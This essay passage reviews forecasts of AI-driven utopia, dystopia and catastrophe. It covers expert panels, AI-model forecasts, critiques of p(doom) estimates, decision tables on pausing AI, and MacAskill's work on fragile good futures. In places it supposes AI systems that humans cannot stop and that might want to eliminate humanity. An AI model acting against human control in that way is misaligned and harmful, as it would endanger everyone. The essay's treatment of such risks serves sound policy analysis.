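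The panel's forecast that comes closest to predicting dystopia is about democracy. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. The median expert expected little change by 2040 overall, but gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by then if AI progress was rapid. Those eight include the United States, India, Germany and Japan. This figure isn't an estimate of the probability of AI-Dystopia, because a country can be authoritarian without being a dystopia with automated police, and a democracy could leave most of its people poor. Of all these forecasters, only the users of Metaculus and Manifold estimated that probability directly, and their answers range from 9% to about 25%.

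The panel's forecasts depend heavily on how likely rapid progress is, and the institute at first misdescribed its evidence on this. It reported a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030, but it had asked each expert what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would say so should answer 23%, even though that expert expects the majority to reject the scenario. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

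The experts may have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2025 the median expert gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In spring 2026 the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, the research group METR estimated that one model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure. These are only two cases, and an event given a 20% chance can happen without the forecast being wrong. But if progress is faster than the panel thought, the forecasts that assume rapid progress deserve more weight, both those of longer lives and those of a higher risk of catastrophe.

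Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, the median expert on the panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 5% and 12% for nearly the same event. The later figures are less than half the earlier ones, even though AI improved greatly between the two surveys. The most likely explanation is that the institute asked different experts, which would mean that the results depend a good deal on how the experts are chosen.

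### Forecasts by AI models

Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has also published forecasts by AI models. It asks four leading models about the same kind of catastrophe and takes the median (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The first medians were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, all higher than the human experts' figures.

AI models have earned some trust as forecasters. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus contest that summer, a margin that could easily have been luck. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. But Alexander adds that researchers still have to learn how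 far this success carries over to other kinds of question, and no forecaster, human or machine, has a record on events 75 years away. The models may also have read many of the human forecasts, in which case their answers partly repeat them. The models also disagree with one another. GPT-6 Astra put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 7.5%, five times Opus 5's estimate of 1.5%. That gap is nearly as wide as the one between AI experts and superforecasters in 2022.

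## Why the probabilities are hard to assign, and how to decide without them

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters have no reference class for automated economies, because no country has ever had such an economy.

### What makes these futures hard to forecast

Forecasters can borrow a reference class, but their answer then depends on which one they choose. Someone who compares AI to the steam engine will expect disruption followed by higher wages, while someone who compares it to the arrival of a more intelligent species will expect the less intelligent one to die out. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far doesn't help much, because the worry is about systems that don't exist yet. The count would probably suggest a very low risk of extinction, but only from current AI, as the blogger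 titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

People also disagree about which futures are good. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to the people living in it, but only a 20% chance that it will look like utopia to us as well. The worlds that would look like utopia only to their inhabitants include some where entertainment keeps everyone very happy but something important has been lost, much as in *Brave New World*. Two forecasters who expected the same events could therefore put the chance of utopia at 40% and 20%, because they judged those worlds by different standards.

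A good society can also turn into a bad one, so a forecast has to specify a date. If a good automated society has a 10% chance each decade of falling permanently under the control of a few owners, the chance that it is still good is 90% after ten years but only about 35% after a hundred.

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

If people also had a 10% chance each decade of overthrowing the owners, the figure after a century would be about 55%. A forecaster asked only "which future will AI lead to?" could defend any of these answers.

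A forum commenter objected that Aaronson and Barak made their five categories look well separated by choosing very different worlds, when one person's decision could put two nearly identical worlds in different categories. The failed Moscow coup of 1991 is an example of how close the boundary can be. The commenter also complained that the categories describe outcomes rather than the conditions that produce them, so they don't help anyone decide what to do.

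Aaronson and Barak had allowed for mixtures, but the forecasting websites turned their list into a question whose answers must add up to 100%, so forecasters can't assign a probability to anything in between. Avin uses the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for this habit of attending only to the extremes.

Nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction that came true. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use a thought experiment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* to show that a forecaster's record on other questions is little help. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, penalises a forecaster by the square of the error, so the penalty for saying 1% about something that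 doesn't happen is only 0.01², or 0.0001. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the accurate forecaster would get the better score. With the logarithmic score, another standard rule, it would take about a hundred million, which is 27,000 years' work at ten forecasts a day. An excellent record on elections therefore can't show whether someone's estimate of the chance of extinction is thousands of times too high.

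Finally, forecasts can change what people do. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid on course for the Earth. If engineers were certain to deflect it, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be a mistake. Astronomers can avoid the confusion by estimating the risk if nobody acts. There is no equivalent estimate for AI, because AI wouldn't exist unless people built it, and companies make it more controllable partly so that customers will buy it. A low estimate of the risk from AI might mean that the forecaster thinks safety work is unnecessary, or expects it to succeed.

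### Whether the estimates should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction. A government that restricts people's freedom owes reasons to everyone affected, including those who reasonably disagree. For example, it needs more than a guess to justify forbidding a company to release a model openly.

They recognise three ways to justify a probability. One is to count past cases, but there are none of AI causing human extinction. Another is to derive it from a theory. For asteroids, scientists can estimate how often large impacts occur from thousands of small ones, and use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin farming. Nobody has a comparable theory of how societies develop and govern AI. The third is to trust a forecaster's judgement because of their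 record, which fails for the reasons given in the thought experiment.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score adds to this bias by giving an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to an event that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to answer near the top of their range. The numbers can also mislead the people who use them. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

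They object to the quality of these particular estimates. They largely agree with Alexander, who argues in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people can sensibly give probabilities for one-off events, such as a landing on Mars before 2050. They also support forecasts of AI milestones if the milestone is meaningful. In 2024 Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by exam performance, which is weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers.

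The argument is weaker for dystopias than for extinction. Many of the events that could lead to a dystopia have happened before. Democracies have become dictatorships, rulers have lived off oil revenue, and machines have replaced whole occupations. Forecasters can count these cases, and because such events are fairly common, their errors show up quickly. If someone gave each of 40 unrelated events a 25% chance and none happened, the forecasts would almost certainly be wrong, because the chance of that result would be 0.75⁴⁰, or about one in 100,000. But history has no example of the last step, in which rulers no longer need anybody's help.

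The argument against assigning a probability to extinction applies at least as strongly to utopia. People can agree on what extinction means, but readers disagree about whether the Culture is a utopia. No one has observed a whole society without necessary work, either. Pensioners and the idle rich live among people who work for them. Musk's case for continuing to develop AI relies on his estimate that plenty for everyone is the most likely result, which has no better support than the estimates Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

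Some people put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, because restrictions limit freedom. But a company that builds a dangerous machine exposes people to a risk they never accepted, so it seems fair to ask both sides for reasons.

Forecasters reply that refusing to state a probability only hides the guess. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a forecast. In a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Englander agreed, but thought the policies should also help if the risk were high.

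Stating numbers also helps people catch mistakes. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI cyberattack at one in a hundred. They also say that, after such an attack, they would put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand. These answers are inconsistent, because the last two imply that the chance of extinction is at least one in 100,000.

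1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

The probability of the cyberattack route alone is ten times the total they started with. Nobody would have noticed this inconsistency if they had used "very unlikely", "unlikely" and "more worrying" instead of numbers.

People can also use numbers to track how opinion changes. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera ran a headline saying it would not. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example supports forecasting wars, which are common enough to study and where forecasters soon learn whether they were right, more than it supports forecasting extinction.

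Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case against using a survey's average estimate to decide on an expensive policy. But a government that ignores the estimates still has to act or not act, and either choice could turn out badly. It can often choose without knowing the exact probability.

### Ways to decide without a single number

One way is to ask for a range instead of a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) explains a method that separates randomness from ignorance. For example, a die might have three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. At least one face and at most four have stars, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6 and the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who has to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star, but that number doesn't show that half the faces are hidden.

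Lohn applies this to two groups of experts, one that puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and another that puts it at 25%. Both groups could see equally strong evidence that a catastrophe will happen.

| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% |
| Worried group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% |

Without the "don't know" column, catastrophe accounts for 0.1% of the first group's certainty and 25% of the second's. If these were their real views, the two groups should argue about the evidence that AI is safe, because they already agree about the evidence that it is dangerous. The figures are hypothetical, and Lohn admits that the method still attaches numbers to things nobody knows. The results also depend on how an analyst fills in what the experts leave unstated. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of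 a catastrophe, their combined Belief in one is 32% if they don't know about the rest, but only 3% or 4% if they are certain that the rest is safe.

Another way is to forecast outcomes under different policies. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates the chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity. He puts it at 50% if companies took only the precautions that ordinary business encourages, and 20% if they took the precautions they take now. For a government deciding whether to require precautions, the difference of 30 percentage points is more useful than either figure.

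These forecasts can still mislead. Alexander notes that a pause in AI development is more likely in worlds that are safer anyway, for example because an early accident has frightened people into being careful. The risk in worlds with a pause would then be lower partly because of the accident. Using what he calls "fake numbers", he also puts the chances that humanity destroys itself during a 30-year pause at 5% each for biological weapons, nuclear war and social decline. He still thinks such a pause would probably be worthwhile, and that one of about five years clearly would be.

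Governments can also watch for early signs, but only some signs help to tell the futures apart. Job losses would occur on the way to both the Culture and *Player Piano*. Governments would learn more from who receives the income from the machines, or whether courts can still stop a government that commands the machines. Suppose a sign would appear in 60% of good futures and 20% of bad ones. Someone who thought the two equally likely should raise their estimate of the chance of a good future to 75% after seeing it. If the sign would appear in 80% of both, seeing it should not change their estimate.

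Role-playing can reveal problems that a list of probabilities would miss. Avin points out that surveys show what experts think but not why. In scenario planning, a team works through several possible futures, while in a wargame the players take opposing roles. One might run an AI company, another a finance ministry and a third a rival country. If the minister announces a tax on automated factories, the company might move them to the rival country. Avin's survey of methods led to *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about AI. Such exercises need skilled organisers, and they don't show how likely any outcome is, because players may choose a move to make the game more interesting.

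### Three policies and four futures

Some policies are better than others whatever happens. As the forum commenter advised, the table lists conditions a government can't choose, rather than outcomes its policy would affect. The scores are invented and run from 0, for extinction, to 10, for a society in which everyone lives very well.

| | AI stalls | AI is controllable and its owners share | AI is controllable and its owners don't share | AI is hard to control |
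|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Build fast, with a levy | 5 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Pause for ten years, with a levy | 4 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The levy taxes AI companies only if their profits exceed a tenth of the country's income, and divides the money equally among its people. It collects nothing if AI stalls, makes no difference if the owners would have shared anyway, and helps a great deal if they wouldn't have. Building fast with the levy is at least as good in every column as building fast without it, so a government can choose between them without any probabilities. This would no longer be true if the levy drove companies abroad, because it would do some harm in the second column.

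Whether to pause does depend on a probability. Compared with building fast with the levy, pausing loses one point in each of the first three columns and gains four in the last. If p is the chance that AI is hard to control, pausing is better when

4p > 1 − p, or p > 20%.

A government could decide without settling which of its advisers was right, unless the range of their estimates included 20%. It could build if the estimates ran from 1% to 10%, and pause if they ran from 30% to 60%.

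The scores matter as much as the probabilities. Someone who counted all the people who might ever live could think that avoiding extinction was worth 99 points instead of four, and would then choose to pause if the risk were above 1%. With a large enough score, even a tiny probability would justify any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a very small chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they give up on earth.

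A cautious government might choose the policy whose worst result is least bad. That is the pause, which never scores below 4. But a government following this rule would choose the pause even if the chance that AI was hard to control were one in a billion. The pause fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible, while the levy passes. However, the levy does nothing in the last column, so it doesn't meet Englander's request for policies that also help if the risk is high. Cheap safety tests might meet both conditions.

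### Why very good futures may be rare

Even with exact probabilities, people would still disagree about how much better one future is than another. "No Easy Eutopia", an essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), compares futures on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve is worth 1. A future is worth 0.8 if having it for certain is exactly as good as an 80% chance of the best future and a 20% chance of extinction. The essay calls a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least 0.5, and a eutopia if it is worth at least 0.9.

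Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people who live in peace on a restored Earth or beyond it. Most readers would probably give it a high score. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it could still lose most of its possible value through a mistake its inhabitants wouldn't notice, just as many people in past societies saw nothing wrong with slavery. For example, its people might own conscious software and treat it as a tool. If they gave the software votes instead, it could soon outnumber them and take control, which would be a disaster if human values matter most. Often, no choice is acceptable under every reasonable moral view.

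One bad mistake can outweigh many successes if the value of a future comes from multiplying its qualities together. Suppose a society scores 1 out of 1 for happiness, freedom, diversity and fairness, but 0.1 for its treatment of digital minds. The average of its five scores is 0.82, but their product is only 0.1. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's simple model, five qualities each take a random value between 0 and 1. The average quality is 0.5, but the average value of the future is only

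0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

They also ask which moral views would make a mostly great future easy to reach. On some views, twice as many good lives are always twice as good. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views settling the whole Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what was possible. On other views, there is a limit to how good things can get, which seems to make a mostly great future easier to reach. But if such a view counts good and bad things separately, a tiny proportion of suffering can greatly reduce the value of the future. In a civilisation spread over 10²² stars, a single star system of misery might cancel half the value of everything else.

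A mostly great future is easy to achieve only if a view sets a low limit on the value of the difference humanity makes, and subtracts the bad from the good before applying that limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill also find this view implausible. It implies that if millions of galaxies of happiness exactly balanced millions of galaxies of misery, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

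Their conclusion implies that if most good futures are worth less than 0.6, a 60% chance of eutopia with a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of one of those futures, even a wonderful one. Many people will reject this, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it isn't intuitive. They add that a gamble can be better in their sense and still be wrong to take. To show how much the choice depends on the moral view, they compare two options. The safe one has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The risky one has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If eutopia counts as 1, dystopia as −1 and the common-sense utopia as 0.8, the safe option is better.

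safe: 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77

risky: 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6

On a view that sets no upper limit on how good a future can be, the common-sense utopia might be worth only 0.0001. The safe option would then score about 0.05, and the risky one would still score 0.6. Both calculations use the same probabilities, so better forecasts could not settle the argument.

Multiplying the five qualities can also exaggerate the difficulty, because they may be correlated. A society that thinks carefully about justice may also think carefully about digital minds. If all five always had the same random value, the average value of the future would be 1/6, or about 17%, more than five times as high as when they vary independently.

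Another objection is that if good futures are so fragile, there is little point in trying to improve them. If ten qualities each scored 0.1, raising one of them to 1 would make the future ten times as good, but it would still be only a billionth as good as the best one. People might do more good by assuming that the future is less fragile and preventing the disasters that could spoil it. The objection is weaker with five qualities than with ten, and a reform that improved several at once would help more.

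A common-sense utopia would be wonderful to live in even if it were worth 0.0001 on this scale, a small fraction of the best possible future. Many more futures would satisfy someone who wants everyone to be safe, free and well fed than would count as eutopia, and the argument gives that person little reason to expect failure.

Moorhouse and MacAskill claim only that people probably won't reach eutopia by accident, not that it is unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but engineers build them because they are trying to. A companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, asks whether future people would similarly aim at the best outcomes. It says MacAskill once expected humanity, if it survived, to achieve less than 1% of the value it could. In *Better Futures*, he says his view is close to "less than 10%". Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about numbers that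 aren't based on past cases or a theory apply to both figures.

### Keeping good futures within reach

Since people don't know what the best future looks like, MacAskill suggests aiming for "viatopia", a state from which they could find out and get there. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) compares this to a teenager getting a good education without knowing what to do in life, and to lost travellers climbing to higher ground to look around.

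MacAskill offers viatopia as an alternative to two older approaches. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and try to build it, but many of their designs, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, now look dystopian. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", or fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this won't be enough if superintelligence creates many huge problems at once, because people will need a way to decide which to tackle first.

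His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes plenty of goods, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. People would also need to be able to reflect on their values, debate them so that better arguments win, and keep many futures open. The Culture would do well on goods and science, but if its critics are right that nobody can change the founding Minds' values, it would do badly at keeping futures open.

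The list contains a conflict, because MacAskill also wants these arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. As in the Culture, that would mean locking in some values, which somebody would have to choose before the debate had finished. Others think the idea is too vague to guide policy. One economic objection is that well-run markets might be the best route, in which case governments should concentrate on preventing monopolies and taxing companies for the harm they do to others.

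Viatopia gives some guidance on whether to pause AI. A country that pauses can start again later, but one that releases an AI it can't control may never get another chance. That favours pausing if the chance of losing control is substantial. However, a pause also closes off some futures, including those of people who die waiting for a cure that AI would have found.
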